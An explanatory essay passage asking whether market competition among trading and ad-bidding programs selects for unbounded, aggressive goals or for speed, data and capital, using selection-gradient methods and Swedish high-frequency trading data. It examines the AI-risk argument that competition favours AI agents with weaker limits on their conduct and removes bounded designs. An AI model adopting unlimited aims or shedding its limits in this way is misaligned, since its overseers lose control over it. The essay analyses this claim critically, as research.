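# Does competition among trading and ad-bidding algorithms select for aggressive goals, or for speed, data and capital?

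## How do trading and ad-bidding algorithms compete?

Algorithmic trading uses computer programs to decide when to buy or sell securities, at what price and in what quantity. Programmatic advertising uses programs to buy and sell advertising space on websites and in apps, often one view at a time. In both markets, programs compete in auctions that finish before a person could react. The fastest kind of algorithmic trading is high-frequency trading (HFT), in which firms hold positions briefly and measure their reaction times in microseconds (millionths of a second) or less. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) put typical estimates of HFT's share of American stock trading at half of total volume or higher, but warned that the term was not yet clearly defined.

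Writers on AI risk cite these markets because software already competes there for money with little human involvement in each decision. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, lists advertising and securities trading among the tasks that companies already give to AI. He argues that agents with weaker limits on their conduct will generally outperform agents with stronger ones because they have more options. A related argument is that competition removes AI designs with limited aims. If so, markets that have run on software for years should show some trace of this. However, Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, starts from the observation that these markets have always rewarded "speed, scale, and quality in information processing". A program with a very modest goal could have all of these qualities.

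### The limit order book

More than half of the world's financial markets use electronic limit order books, according to *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015). A limit order book is a running list of offers to buy (bids) and offers to sell (asks), each with a price and a quantity. Hanifan and Cartlidge (2019), in *Fools Rush In*, a study of simulated trading programs, give a small example:

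| Price | Side | Units |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | ask | 1 |
| 1.03 | ask | 3 |
| 1.01 | ask | 1 |
| 0.99 | ask (best) | 2 |
| 0.97 | bid (best) | 1 |
| 0.96 | bid | 2 |
| 0.94 | bid | 1 |
| 0.90 | bid | 1 |

The best bid is 0.97 and the best ask is 0.99. The gap between them, 0.02, is the spread. Nothing trades while every bid stays below every ask.

A newcomer can buy by taking a standing offer or by posting a bid and waiting for a seller to take it. An order to buy at 0.99 or above trades immediately at 0.99, but only two units are for sale at that price and a third would cost 1.01, so larger orders cost more per unit. A bid at 0.97 saves 0.02 a unit if it trades, but it may never trade.

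Most exchanges rank posted orders by price and then by time of arrival. Our newcomer's bid at 0.97 would stand behind the unit already waiting there, while a bid at 0.98 would go straight to the front. Shaver, one of the programs that Hanifan and Cartlidge tested, beats the current best price by the smallest permitted step whenever its own price limit allows. Speed is useful even to a patient trader, because the earlier of two orders at the same price trades first.

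Traders call an order that takes a standing offer "aggressive" and an order that waits "passive". The terms describe only the order, not how much its sender ultimately wants.

### Market making and arbitrage

A market maker posts orders to both buy and sell. In the example, it would bid 0.97 and offer at 0.99. If a seller takes the bid and a buyer then takes the offer, the firm earns 0.02 and holds no inventory. Many exchanges also pay a small rebate on posted orders that trade. The SEC identifies the spread and these rebates as the main sources of a market maker's profit, and notes that such firms may cancel 90% or more of their orders, often within a second.

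Market makers cancel offers because posted prices become outdated. Suppose news makes an asset worth 1.05 while a market maker is still offering to sell it at 0.99. Whoever takes the offer first gains 0.06, so the market maker has to withdraw it before a rival's order arrives.

Arbitrage means buying a thing in one place and selling its equivalent in another for slightly more. If a fund that holds a basket of stocks trades for less than the stocks themselves, for example, a firm can buy the fund, sell the stocks and keep the difference. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, by Budish, Cramton and Shim, illustrates where such gaps come from. It plots the prices of a fund and a futures contract, the two largest securities that track the S&P 500 (an index of large American companies), on an ordinary day in 2011. The two prices moved together almost perfectly over the whole day, but this relation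 broke down at very short intervals. When one price moves an instant before the other, the first firm to act can profit from the gap.

Arbitrage firms mostly take offers, while market makers mostly post them. The SEC points out that they may well trade with each other and both profit, so a profitable program in these markets need not have beaten the program on the other side of its trade. It competes instead with programs that tried to make the same trade but acted too late.

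### Latency and co-location

Latency is the delay between a market event and a trader's response reaching the exchange. It includes the signal's travel time and computing time. Lower latency lets a firm withdraw a stale offer sooner. It also helps to be faster than competitors, "even if only by a microsecond", as the SEC puts it. If a firm and its rivals all halve their delays, the firm's place in the queue stays the same.

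Firms shorten the journey by renting space for their computers in the exchange's own data centre, which is called co-location. Deutsche Börse's *Co-location services*, a price page from the German exchange operator, lists the rent of a cabinet in Frankfurt at €2,330 to €3,910 a month in January 2023. Fast connections to its Xetra stock market start at €6,000 a month each, and a firm needs one for market data and another for orders. The cheapest working arrangement therefore comes to a little over €14,000 a month before smaller charges, which would deter a hobbyist but probably not a professional trading firm.

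Exchanges try to treat co-located customers alike. In *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025), Deutsche Börse guarantees that no two customers' cables differ by more than 0.35 metres, a difference of 1.75 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). On the busiest products of Eurex, the group's derivatives exchange, around ten firms reacted in under 2,830 nanoseconds in February 2025. The exchange's own equipment accounted for at least 2,787 of those, so all ten firms fell within a range of 43 nanoseconds. Even a few nanoseconds can decide which firm comes first. When one message reached a network switch more than 3 nanoseconds ahead of another, Deutsche Börse never saw the later one overtake it.

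The fastest firms start sending an order when the first bits of a market data message arrive, before they have read the rest. If the rest doesn't warrant the order, they redirect it to an address that discards it. Eurex created that address in 2020 because firms had been loading its system with pointless messages to hold a place in line.

### The ad auction

In 2009, Google launched the first large exchange for auctioning individual ad views, according to *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (Chen, 2025). The process, known as real-time bidding, begins when somebody opens a web page with an empty ad slot. A supply-side platform, an intermediary that works for the publisher, offers the slot to an ad exchange. The exchange sends a bid request to demand-side platforms, companies that bid on behalf of advertisers. The request contains a broad range of data about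 the person, the device and the website (*Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law*, 2025).

Each bidder's software then estimates what the view is worth to one of its clients and replies with an ad and a bid, or with an empty bid to decline. The exchange compares the replies, and the winning ad appears on the page. According to Google's guide for buyers on its exchange, all this takes around a tenth of a second. In a court brief, Google put the volume at 55 million bid requests per second.

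How does a program value a single view? Chen works through a campaign on LinkedIn, the professional networking site. An advertiser has $1,000 to spend on clicks from machine-learning engineers and might set a ceiling of $2 a click. When an engineer opens the site, a model predicts the probability that this person will click on the ad. Autobidding software, which sets bids from the advertiser's stated budget and target, works out how much to offer. The platform then ranks the competing ads by a score, commonly the expected payment per thousand views:

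score = probability of a click × bid per click × 1,000

If an advertiser bids $2 a click and the predicted probability of a click is 1%, its score is $20 per thousand views. A rival that bids $3 with a predicted probability of 0.5% scores $15 and loses, despite the higher bid. In a second-price auction, the winner pays only what it needed to beat the runner-up, in this case $1.50 a click. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so bidders offer less than they think the view is worth.

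In an ad auction, a bid has to arrive before the deadline, but arriving earlier gives it no priority, unlike in an order book. A bidder that is too slow is excluded, and a very fast one gains little beyond extra time to compute.

Some companies run the auction and also bid in it for their customers. Chen lists Google, Meta, Amazon and LinkedIn among the firms with in-house systems that serve both sides and draw on data about their own users. In a long antitrust case, a US court found in April 2025 that Google had illegally exploited its dominance of advertising technology. *Google won't be forced to break up its ads business* (Axios, 2026) reports that on 2 September 2026 the judge declined to split the business and said she would require changes in its conduct instead. A bidding program that does well inside such a system may owe much of its success to its owner's data and position.

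### How selection could work

Natural selection does not require genes. Hendrycks takes three general requirements from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must differ (variation), later versions must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants must spread faster than others (differential fitness).

Trading programs plausibly meet all of them. The programs in Hanifan and Cartlidge's experiments range from one that quotes random prices within its limit to one that estimates the market's equilibrium price and adjusts its profit margin accordingly. Retention is also easy, because a firm keeps code that has worked and builds the next version on it. Hendrycks stresses that imitating a successful rival is enough for retention, even without exact copying.

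Differential fitness depends on how people respond to profit, because profit alone does not multiply a program. The owner can put more capital behind a profitable program (growth), or competitors can build something similar (imitation). Programs that lose money shrink or stop (exit), sometimes abruptly. Hanifan and Cartlidge note that a malfunction in a leading automated system can bankrupt its owner in under an hour.

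The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the formal basis for applying Darwinian reasoning outside biology, divides the change in a population into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w·Δz) / w̄

Here z is the value of some trait in each program, w is the factor by which the program grows, and a bar marks an average. The first term is selection, which shifts the average trait value towards that of the faster-growing programs. The second term is change within each program from one period to the next.

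Selection can change the average reaction time of trading programs much less than rewriting their code does. Suppose two programs trade equal amounts of capital. Program A reacts in 3 microseconds and program B in 5, for an average of 4. Over a year, A's capital grows by 10% and B's stays level, so the average weighted by capital falls to about 3.95. If B's owner also rewrites the code so that B reacts in 3 microseconds, the average falls to 3. Selection accounts for about a twentieth of a microsecond of that drop, and the rewrite accounts for the rest. The covariance between speed and capital growth also doesn't establish that speed earned A its profit, because A may have had better forecasts and just happened to be fast.

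The calculation treats programs as the units that grow or shrink, but often the units are firms. Managers at one firm may run many strategies and move money from the weak to the strong, which selects among algorithms. When a whole company expands or fails, the selection is among firms, and the company's algorithms grow or disappear along with its server cabinets, data and credit lines. A mediocre program in a rich firm can therefore outlast a better one in a poor firm. In advertising, an algorithm's survival depends even less on the firm it bids for, because one platform bids for many clients. An advertiser can go out of business while the software that bid for it continues unchanged.

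The population of programs also changes when a firm rewrites its own code, even though no program has outgrown another. Engineers study the losses, test a change and install it. Hendrycks counts this kind of version-by-version revision as retention, using Google's Chrome browser as his example, and that is fair insofar as each version resembles the last. But the engineers choose changes they expect to improve results, and they can add a limit to a program as easily as they can remove one.

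### Bounded aims and maximizers

A bounded-aim design is a system that can fully meet its goal at some finite level and gains nothing by going further. For example, if a pension fund uses an execution algorithm to buy 10,000 shares, the program is finished once it has bought the last share. Such programs are common. The consultancy Greenwich (2021) found that the most popular algorithmic strategies among investors in US stocks in 2020 included "implementation shortfall", which tries to stay close to the price at the moment of the decision to trade, and VWAP, which aims for the day's average price weighted by volume. Implementation shortfall alone made up 20% of the volume that investors traded by algorithm. Only the quantity is bounded in these orders, because if the program is told to get the lowest possible cost, a cheaper purchase is always better while the order is open.

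A maximizer is a system for which more of its objective is always better. A market-making program that pursues profit is a maximizer because, after it has earned $1,000, another dollar adds as much to its objective as the first did. The SEC draws a similar contrast between investors and firms that detect large orders and trade ahead of them. An investor looks specifically for a buyer or a seller to reach a set position. The firm that trades ahead is largely indifferent to whether the large trader is buying or selling, because it can profit from either.

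Maximizers can operate under constraints, which limit their methods or their exposure. The SEC lists among the usual traits of HFT firms that they end the day holding as little as possible. Such a rule limits a program's risk but not how much profit it seeks. Gong expects "bounded autonomy", with AI agents working under human control, to prevail in finance for now. Human supervision is also a constraint, but a supervised agent may still have an objective without a ceiling. Conversely, a program ordered to buy 10,000 shares at any price, by any route, has a bounded aim and hardly any constraints.

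## What counts as aggressiveness, and how can selection on it be detected?

A trading program can be aggressive in at least five senses, and a program that is aggressive in one sense may be cautious in the others.

### Five senses of aggressiveness

The traders' sense, order aggressiveness, concerns only how often a program takes standing offers. People also call a program aggressive if it has a large appetite for risk, accepting a high chance of loss for a chance of gain. A computer scientist may mean optimization strength, which is how well a method finds high-scoring actions, whatever the goal. Arguments about AI risk usually concern an objective with no stopping point, so that no amount of profit is enough, or a readiness to break rules. Goal aggressiveness covers both the lack of a stopping point and the lack of limits on means.

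A very fast market maker can have low order aggressiveness and run little risk because its positions are tiny. It is still a maximizer if it pursues profit without limit. An investment fund that trades once a month is much slower and may hold large, risky positions for years, but it too may seek returns without limit.

A less ambitious program can even take more risk than a more ambitious one. Suppose a program has $500,000 and must reach $1 million by Friday to pay a debt, and its owner has no use for more than that. If it has no better way to reach the target, it should stake everything on an even chance of doubling the money, because finishing with $900,000 is no better than finishing with nothing. A program that counts every doubling of its wealth as an equal gain is more ambitious, since more money is always better for it. But it should refuse an even bet between gaining 50% and losing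 50%, because the loss would halve its wealth while the gain would not double it.

How well a program optimizes is also separate from whether its goal has a limit. A powerful solver might work out how to buy exactly 10,000 shares before noon and then stop, while an amateur's crude program might pursue unlimited profit and lose money every day. A program with a limited goal can also break the rules. One meant to push a closing price above $50 might place fake orders and cancel them before anyone can trade, which is illegal manipulation, and then stop once the price gets there.

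These distinctions matter for research because an exchange's records show whether an order took a standing offer, but not the objective behind it, which is in the firm's private code. Order aggressiveness is not a reliable measure of goal aggressiveness. The market maker is a maximizer, yet it mostly waits. An execution program with ten minutes to complete a purchase would place aggressive orders without having an aggressive goal, since it would take every offer available and then stop for good.

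### Selection of a trait and selection for it

Finding that aggressive programs grow faster than the rest doesn't show that aggressiveness made them grow faster, even if goal aggressiveness is measured properly. In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober (2008) distinguishes selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it. There is selection *of* a trait if individuals with the trait have higher average fitness than individuals without it, and selection *for* a trait if having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better.

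Sober's best-known illustration is a sorting toy. In his opponent Jerry Fodor's version, a filter with round holes sorts a batch of marbles. All the round marbles are red and all the square ones are some other colour, so only red marbles get through. There was selection of red marbles, but the selection was for roundness, because a round green marble would also have passed.

Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini later argued that when two traits always occur together, as pumping blood and making thumping noises do in hearts, natural selection cannot be for one and not the other. Sober (2010) replies in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* that "selection for" is a claim about causes, and that scientists separate causes by changing one thing at a time. If whisky with ice makes you tipsy, you can try the whisky without ice, and then the ice with water. Geneticists do much the same when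 they disable one of two linked genes, then the other, then both.

The same problem could arise with trading firms. If every fast program were a maximizer and every slow one had a bounded aim, nobody could tell from profit records which trait earned the money. An experimenter could still try to find the answer by slowing down a maximizer or speeding up a program with a bounded aim.

Sober also describes genetic hitchhiking, in which selection for one gene also spreads a neighbouring gene on the same chromosome, even if the neighbour is useless or harmful. Aggressive goals might spread among algorithms in the same way if selection favours speed and the faster algorithms also tend to have more aggressive goals.

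### The Lande–Arnold method

Traits in real populations usually overlap only in part, and then a statistical method can help to separate them. Biologists mostly use the one that Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, introduced. Before that paper, as Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, recounts, field biologists typically estimated selection on one trait at a time. The method rests on a short equation:

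S = Pβ, and therefore β = P⁻¹S

- **S** is the selection differential. It has one entry for each trait, namely the trait's average after selection minus its average before.
- **β** (beta) is the selection gradient. It also has one entry for each trait, which gives the change in relative success when that trait rises by one unit and the other measured traits stay the same.
- **P** is the matrix (a square table) of the traits' variances and covariances before selection. The variances lie on the diagonal, and the other entries show how strongly each pair of traits varies together.
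- **P⁻¹** is the inverse of P, the matrix that undoes multiplication by P.

Relative success, w, is an individual's success divided by the population's average. Holsinger (2001) shows in his course notes, *Selection on multiple characters*, that S then equals Cov(w, z), the covariance between w and the traits z. This is the selection term of the Price equation, now for several traits. In practice, researchers obtain β from an ordinary multiple regression of relative success on all the traits.

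Biologists usually measure a trait's average "after selection" among the survivors, but for trading programs the average can be weighted by the capital each program controls at the end of the period.

Comparing averages alone can make a trait that affects survival look unimportant, as one of Lande and Arnold's own data sets shows. After a storm on Lake Michigan, Arnold collected 94 bugs along the shore, 39 alive and 55 dead. According to the figures Holsinger gives, the survivors' thoraxes were only 0.06 of a standard deviation smaller than the average before the storm. The gradient for thorax size, however, was +0.58, so a larger thorax helped considerably among bugs that were alike in the other measured traits. Bugs with large thoraxes also tended to have large wings (the correlation was 0.71), and large wings were a severe handicap, with a gradient of −0.74. Multiplying the correlation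 by the wing gradient gives −0.53, which cancels nearly all of the thorax's benefit, and smaller contributions from two other traits pushed the total below zero.

A trait can also increase without benefiting its owner. In 1977 a drought killed most of the finches on Daphne Major, one of the Galápagos islands, and the survivors were larger in every measured trait than the population had been before. CSHL Press' *Selection on Multiple Traits* reports selection gradients that favoured heavier birds and deeper beaks, but no evidence of selection on beak length. Beaks may have become longer only because length was correlated with the other two traits.

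### A worked example with speed and aggressiveness

In a large hypothetical population of trading programs, researchers measure speed and goal aggressiveness and standardize both traits to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The two traits correlate at 0.6. Relative success is the factor by which a program's capital grows over a year, divided by the average factor for all programs. Only speed affects it, and each extra standard deviation of speed adds 0.5, so β is 0.5 for speed and 0 for aggressiveness.

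With standardized traits, the diagonal entries of P are 1 and the other entries are the correlation, 0.6. Multiplying out gives:

S(speed) = 1 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.5

S(aggressiveness) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 1 × 0 = 0.3

Average aggressiveness rises by 0.3 of a standard deviation in a year, although it has no effect on success. All of the increase is indirect selection. (An effect of 0.5 is large and serves to keep the arithmetic visible. Svensson cites a survey of thousands of estimates from wild populations in which the average gradient was 0.16.)

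A researcher who starts with the observed changes can work backwards. For two standardized traits with correlation r, the inverse matrix gives:

β(aggressiveness) = [S(aggressiveness) − r × S(speed)] / (1 − r²)

Here this is (0.3 − 0.6 × 0.5) / 0.64 = 0, which is the right answer.

Now suppose that aggressiveness does harm. Perhaps aggressive programs attract fines, or occasionally trade themselves into large losses. Let β be 0.5 for speed and −0.2 for aggressiveness:

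S(speed) = 0.5 + 0.6 × (−0.2) = 0.38

S(aggressiveness) = 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.1

Aggressive programs still spread, even though each would do better with the same speed and more modest aims. With these effects, aggressiveness spreads whenever its correlation with speed exceeds 0.4. An observer who saw only that aggressive programs were becoming more common would wrongly conclude that aggressiveness improves performance.

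The method can mistake an effect of speed for an effect of aggressiveness. If the researchers in the first example leave speed out, the estimated effect of aggressiveness is 0.3. Measuring speed badly causes a smaller error of the same kind. For example, if random noise accounts for a fifth of the variance in measured speed, the estimated direct effect of aggressiveness is about 0.08, when the true effect is zero. Trading data may well have this problem, because outsiders have to infer a firm's speed from its orders. A small positive gradient for aggressiveness is therefore unconvincing unless speed is measured very well.

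A high correlation between traits also makes β harder to estimate precisely. At a correlation of 0.95, a study needs about ten times as many programs as it would with uncorrelated traits to get the same precision. At a correlation of 1, the formula divides by zero, so β can't be estimated. Sober's distinction still applies, but only an intervention can show which trait is being selected for.

Unmeasured traits are the hardest problem, because the regression does not reveal them. CSHL Press makes this point about the finches and notes that independent evidence helped. Birds with deeper beaks could crack the larger seeds left as the drought went on. Evidence about mechanism can also help in trading, since message records may show a fast program taking an outdated offer just before a rival's order arrives. However, no one can observe the effect of a program's aims as directly.

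### When aggressive aims lead firms to buy speed

So far the correlation of 0.6 has been a bare fact. Its cause turns out to decide how we should read the result.

Edelaar, Otsuka and Luque (2022), in *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution*, discuss an animal whose leg length affects its survival only by changing how fast it can run from predators. If a biologist puts both leg length and running speed into a regression, all the selection appears to fall on running speed, because the regression estimates the effect of leg length with running speed held constant. Longer legs still help the animal survive, by making it faster.

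Goal aggressiveness may work like leg length. A firm that always wants more profit has a reason to pay for a faster connection as long as the connection earns back more than it costs, while a firm that has reached its target does not. If this is where the correlation comes from, one extra standard deviation of aggressiveness produces 0.6 of a standard deviation of speed, which adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to relative success. The 0.3 that looked like a by-product is then the total effect of aggressiveness through all routes. Holding speed fixed hides this effect, because aggressiveness increases success by increasing speed.

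The correlation could also arise in other ways. A firm that happens to be fast may discover how much money it can make and drop whatever modest targets it had. Or a rich parent company may pay for speed and also tolerate ambitious programs. Assume for simplicity that the parent's money helps only through speed. The three accounts then predict exactly the same data:

| Source of the 0.6 correlation | Direct effect of aggressiveness | Total effect | Result if a firm adopts more modest aims |
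|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive aims lead firms to buy speed | 0 | 0.3 | It buys less speed and grows more slowly |
| Speed leads firms to adopt aggressive aims | 0 | 0 | Its growth stays the same |
| Wealth produces both | 0 | 0 | Its growth stays the same |

S, P and β are identical in every row, so we cannot distinguish the rows with any amount of this kind of data. In the first row, aggressiveness causes success, so by Sober's definition there is selection for it, although direct selection on it is zero.

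The total effect can have the opposite sign from the direct one, as Edelaar and colleagues note. In the second version of the example, where aggressiveness has a direct effect of −0.2, the total effect is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 if aggressive aims lead firms to buy speed. Aggressive aims then benefit the firm, even though they would hurt a firm whose speed never changed.

A well-known example from birds shows how a trait can accompany success without causing it. Females that lay early in the season typically raise more young, and laying date is partly heritable, so a standard calculation predicts that birds will evolve to lay earlier, but often they do not. Edelaar and colleagues explain that birds in good physical condition both lay earlier and have more offspring, and that early laying itself often contributes nothing. Likewise, if wealth produces both ambitious programs and success in trading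 firms, a poor firm would gain nothing by copying the ambition.

Predicting what firms will run if nobody intervenes requires the total effect. The direct effect is more useful to an engineer who wants to build a bounded-aim program that can survive in the market, since the engineer can put it in the same data centre as its rivals and pay for speed separately. But competitors keep getting faster, and an owner who is content with a fixed return may eventually stop paying to keep up.

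Svensson stresses that selection acts on traits whether or not they are heritable, while evolution depends on which traits pass to later generations. When a successful program receives more capital, its aims and its speed both gain influence in the market. But a rival that imitates the program may copy only what it can find out. A fast connection is easier to identify and buy than an objective hidden in private code. If imitators acquire speed without aggressive aims, the correlation between the two will weaken, and aggressiveness will spread less through its association with speed.

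### Traits that do not vary

Competition cannot select on a trait that doesn't vary, even one that affects success, because the covariance of a constant with anything is zero. If every high-frequency program is a maximizer, there are no bounded-aim designs for competition to remove, and the winners' profits are no evidence of how such a design would do. The Lande–Arnold equation can't be used either, since a trait with no variance puts a row of zeros in the trait covariance matrix P, which then has no inverse.

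A population of programs that all have unlimited aims could arise in at least two ways. Firms may have once run programs with limited aims in these markets and lost money on them, or nobody may ever have built one, because people start trading firms to make as much money as they can. Only the first history would be evidence that competition removes limited aims.

Biologists have argued about a similar gap. Alan Grafen complained that Lande and Arnold's method detects selection in progress, when most biologists want to know what a trait is good for. He recommended altering the trait to see what happens, for example by adding or removing spots on a butterfly's hindwing. Svensson replies that the two questions are more closely related than Grafen allowed. If a trait's current average is the best value, individuals above or below it should do worse, and Lande and Arnold's regression can show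 that. This works only if such individuals still exist. Where they don't, someone has to create them, which in trading would mean entering programs with bounded aims in a market that has none.

A sample that leaves out failures can also hide variation. Arnold's sample was informative because it included the 55 bugs that died. A data set of trading firms still in business is like a sample of only the surviving bugs. If programs with bounded aims had failed early, they would be missing from the data.

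The amount of variation required for selection depends on the market. On Eurex, the fastest firms differ in speed by only a few nanoseconds, and selection can still act on that difference.

### Success that comes from location or luck

Even when a trait varies and the programs that have it succeed, their success may have little to do with the programs themselves. O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, explains that for the philosopher Godfrey-Smith, populations can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, including how faithfully offspring inherit traits and how far reproductive success depends on an individual's intrinsic character. Burian, in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, gives the example of a pair of twins. Lightning kills one before it can reproduce, and the other has many offspring, but this difference has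 nothing to do with the intrinsic character of either twin. When most success in a population is of this kind, traits become more or less common mainly by chance, which is called drift.

Daniel Dennett gives an example closer to trading in a symposium on the book (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*). An animal's cells that give rise to eggs or sperm can leave descendants in the next generation, while ordinary body cells cannot. He writes that the difference is "location," not any intrinsic property. Co-location has a similar effect on software. Two identical copies of a program would get very different results if one ran in the exchange's data centre and the other in an office across the city.

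Whether an advantage is intrinsic therefore depends on whether we treat the program or the firm as the individual. A program's location is external to it, but the firm chose the server cabinet and pays the rent, so a good location is arguably part of the firm, much as its bank balance is. Selection among firms could thus be strong while selection among their algorithms is weak.

Luck matters more when there are few competitors. If chance alone makes relative success vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of an irrelevant trait among 1,000 programs would typically drift by about 0.016 of the trait's standard deviation in one period. Among ten programs, it would drift by about 0.16, half of the indirect selection in the worked example. The fastest part of a market may contain only about ten firms, so a rise in a trait there over a year or two is weak evidence that the trait caused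 success.

Godfrey-Smith's dimensions shouldn't be expected to yield exact numbers. O'Connor points out that they are hard to measure and that a single score can conceal important differences, and Godfrey-Smith himself is willing to settle for "high" and "low". The dimensions are still useful for checking loose comparisons with nature. Boudry and Friederich use them in *The Selfish Machine* to reply to Hendrycks. They argue that even if AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, how Darwinian it is remains an open question. One of their reasons is that developers borrow improvements from unrelated systems, which tangles the lines of descent. Trading firms that copy one another's methods would have the same effect.

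### Study designs that could separate the traits

The most direct way to detect selection on a trait is to change that trait and leave the others alone. In the long-tailed widowbird, males with longer tails might mate more because females prefer long tails, or because healthy males both grow long tails and attract females. Malte Andersson cut and glued feathers to change the tail length of wild males, and found that longer tails did increase mating success. Svensson uses this case to show why observed correlations need to be tested with experiments.

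A trading experiment could do the same with four versions of one program, combining two speeds with two objectives. The experimenter sets the speed by adding a delay and the objective by editing the code, for instance so that a bounded version stops once it has earned a fixed amount while a maximizer keeps trading. If the fast bounded version earns about as much as the fast maximizer until it reaches its target, aggressiveness brings no direct advantage up to that point. The comparison has to cover earnings before the target is reached as well as final totals, because the maximizer will earn more after the bounded version stops. All four versions need the same capital and optimization strength. These conditions are far easier to meet in simulated contests than in live markets.

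Because such an experiment fixes speed in advance, it cannot measure any effect that aims have through spending on speed. To find the total effect, an experimenter would assign only the aims and let participants decide how much to spend on speed. For example, the experimenter could give teams equal budgets, cap half the teams' bonuses at a set profit, and record which teams pay for faster connections. A capped bonus isn't quite the same as a bounded aim, because people may care about winning for its own sake, but it would test whether wanting more leads to buying more speed.

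Exchanges occasionally create something close to an experiment when they introduce a faster connection or a deliberate delay. This changes firms' speed for reasons unrelated to their aims, so researchers can isolate the effect of speed. Changes in aims are harder to find. A takeover or a new pay scheme might qualify, and researchers could check whether spending on speed rose before or after it. The timing would help show whether the change in aims led to the spending or the reverse, although a takeover may also bring in new capital that increases spending on speed regardless of aims.

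When researchers cannot intervene, they can use path analysis, which divides up the correlations among variables according to an assumed diagram of causes. Kingsolver and Schemske (1991) discuss it as a way to distinguish the actual targets of selection from traits that are merely correlated with them. Path analysis makes the causal assumptions explicit and estimates the strength of each path, but it cannot distinguish between diagrams that predict the same correlations, as the three accounts of speed and aggressiveness do. The sensible standard for observational work in general is to treat any measured gradient as a provisional hypothesis that needs experimental verification, a view Svensson attributes to the biologists Thomas Mitchell-Olds and Ruth Shaw.

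Researchers can also change the environment to find out why a trait is advantageous. Svensson describes studies that altered both the animals' traits and their conditions, such as the number of competitors. Conditions already differ between trading and advertising, since being first matters far more in an order book than in an ad auction. If aggressive aims help only by leading firms to buy speed, most of their advantage should disappear in ad auctions.

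## How much of success in high-frequency trading comes from speed?

Public records of trades rarely name the firms involved, so it is hard to tell whether the fast ones earn more. Sweden's financial regulator does collect the names. *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) used the regulator's data to compare the speed and revenue of 16 HFT firms in 25 large Swedish stocks from 2010 to 2014. The version later published in a finance journal (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2019) reached the same main conclusions.

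### Speed and revenue in Swedish stocks

Firms keep their reaction times secret, so Baron and colleagues inferred them from trades. They looked for cases where somebody took a firm's standing offer and, within a second, the firm took somebody else's offer in the same stock on the same exchange. The gap between the two trades suggests how quickly the firm can react. They defined a firm's latency each month as the value that only 0.1% of its gaps fell below. The fastest firm's latency fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014. Many firms apparently didn't try to keep up. The average across firms stayed near 25 milliseconds (thousandths of a second), and only about half reacted at anything like the leaders' speed.

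Baron and colleagues then ran a regression of the same general kind as Lande and Arnold's. The outcome was a firm's daily trading revenue before fees and other costs. The explanatory traits were its absolute latency, whether it ranked first or in the top five for speed that month, how much stock it held during the day and at the close, how long it held each position, and its order aggressiveness (the share of its volume that came from taking standing offers). With the other measured traits at their averages, the estimates are:

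| Speed rank that month | Revenue per day (kronor) | Trading volume per day (million kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the top five | 10,894 | 198 |
| Second to fifth | 26,345 | 399 |
| First | 50,984 | 680 |

The fastest firm earned roughly $6,500 a day, almost five times the roughly $1,400 earned by a firm outside the five fastest. How much more it earned than the other four firms in the top five is very uncertain, with a plausible range from about zero to 49,000 kronor. After controlling for a firm's speed rank, its absolute latency has no clear effect on its earnings. Consistent with this, the leading firms became several times faster over the five years, while the average firm's revenue showed no trend.

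The fastest firms earned more mainly because they traded more, and they didn't reliably earn more per krona traded. Baron and colleagues conclude that these firms judged trades no better than their rivals but reached more of the good ones in time. Speed also helped both when firms took offers and when they posted their own. After one of the five fastest firms took an offer, the price moved 16% further in its favour over the next ten seconds than it did for other firms. The five fastest also kept more of the spread on offers they posted, probably because they withdrew outdated ones sooner.

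Order aggressiveness mattered much less than speed. An increase of one standard deviation in aggressiveness was associated with 5,481 kronor more revenue a day, but the standard error was 3,865, so the true effect could easily be zero. When latency was measured differently, the effect of aggressiveness on revenue was somewhat larger, at about 6,900 kronor, and statistically significant. More aggressive firms did not earn higher returns on their capital or better returns for the risk they took.

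Latency, rank and the calendar month together explain 17% of the variation in firms' monthly revenue, and adding inventory, holding time and order aggressiveness raises this to 26%. Most of the variation therefore had other sources, such as forecasting skill, choice of strategy, luck or errors in the measured latency. Speed was a large advantage in this market, but slower firms also made money on average and could stay in business.

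### Firms that changed rank

Fast firms may also have better staff or forecasts, and the regression can't rule this out. Baron and colleagues therefore looked at firms whose rank changed. The Stockholm exchange offered a faster co-location connection in March 2011 and another in September 2012, and only some firms bought them. The researchers compared each firm's last full month before an upgrade with the second full month after it, since firms seemed to need time to adapt.

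Three firms rose in rank. Their average revenue went from 9,537 to 52,770 kronor a day, and their trading volume grew by 29%. Four firms fell in rank. Their revenue changed little, from 31,557 to 32,811 kronor, and their trading volume shrank by 11%.

This is evidence that speed itself pays, but seven firms is a tiny sample, and Baron and colleagues call the result suggestive. They report a standard error of 6,533 kronor for the difference between the two groups, although the risers' gain alone has a standard error of 14,841. Combining the two groups' standard errors in the usual way gives about 15,000, which makes the difference much less certain. The risers also earned little before the upgrades, so part of their gain may be a recovery from a bad month.

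Firms also chose whether to upgrade. A firm may have paid for the faster connection because it had just developed a strategy that needed it, or because it was more ambitious than its rivals. Part of the rise in its revenue would then be due to the strategy or the ambition rather than the speed.

### Order type and speed in US futures

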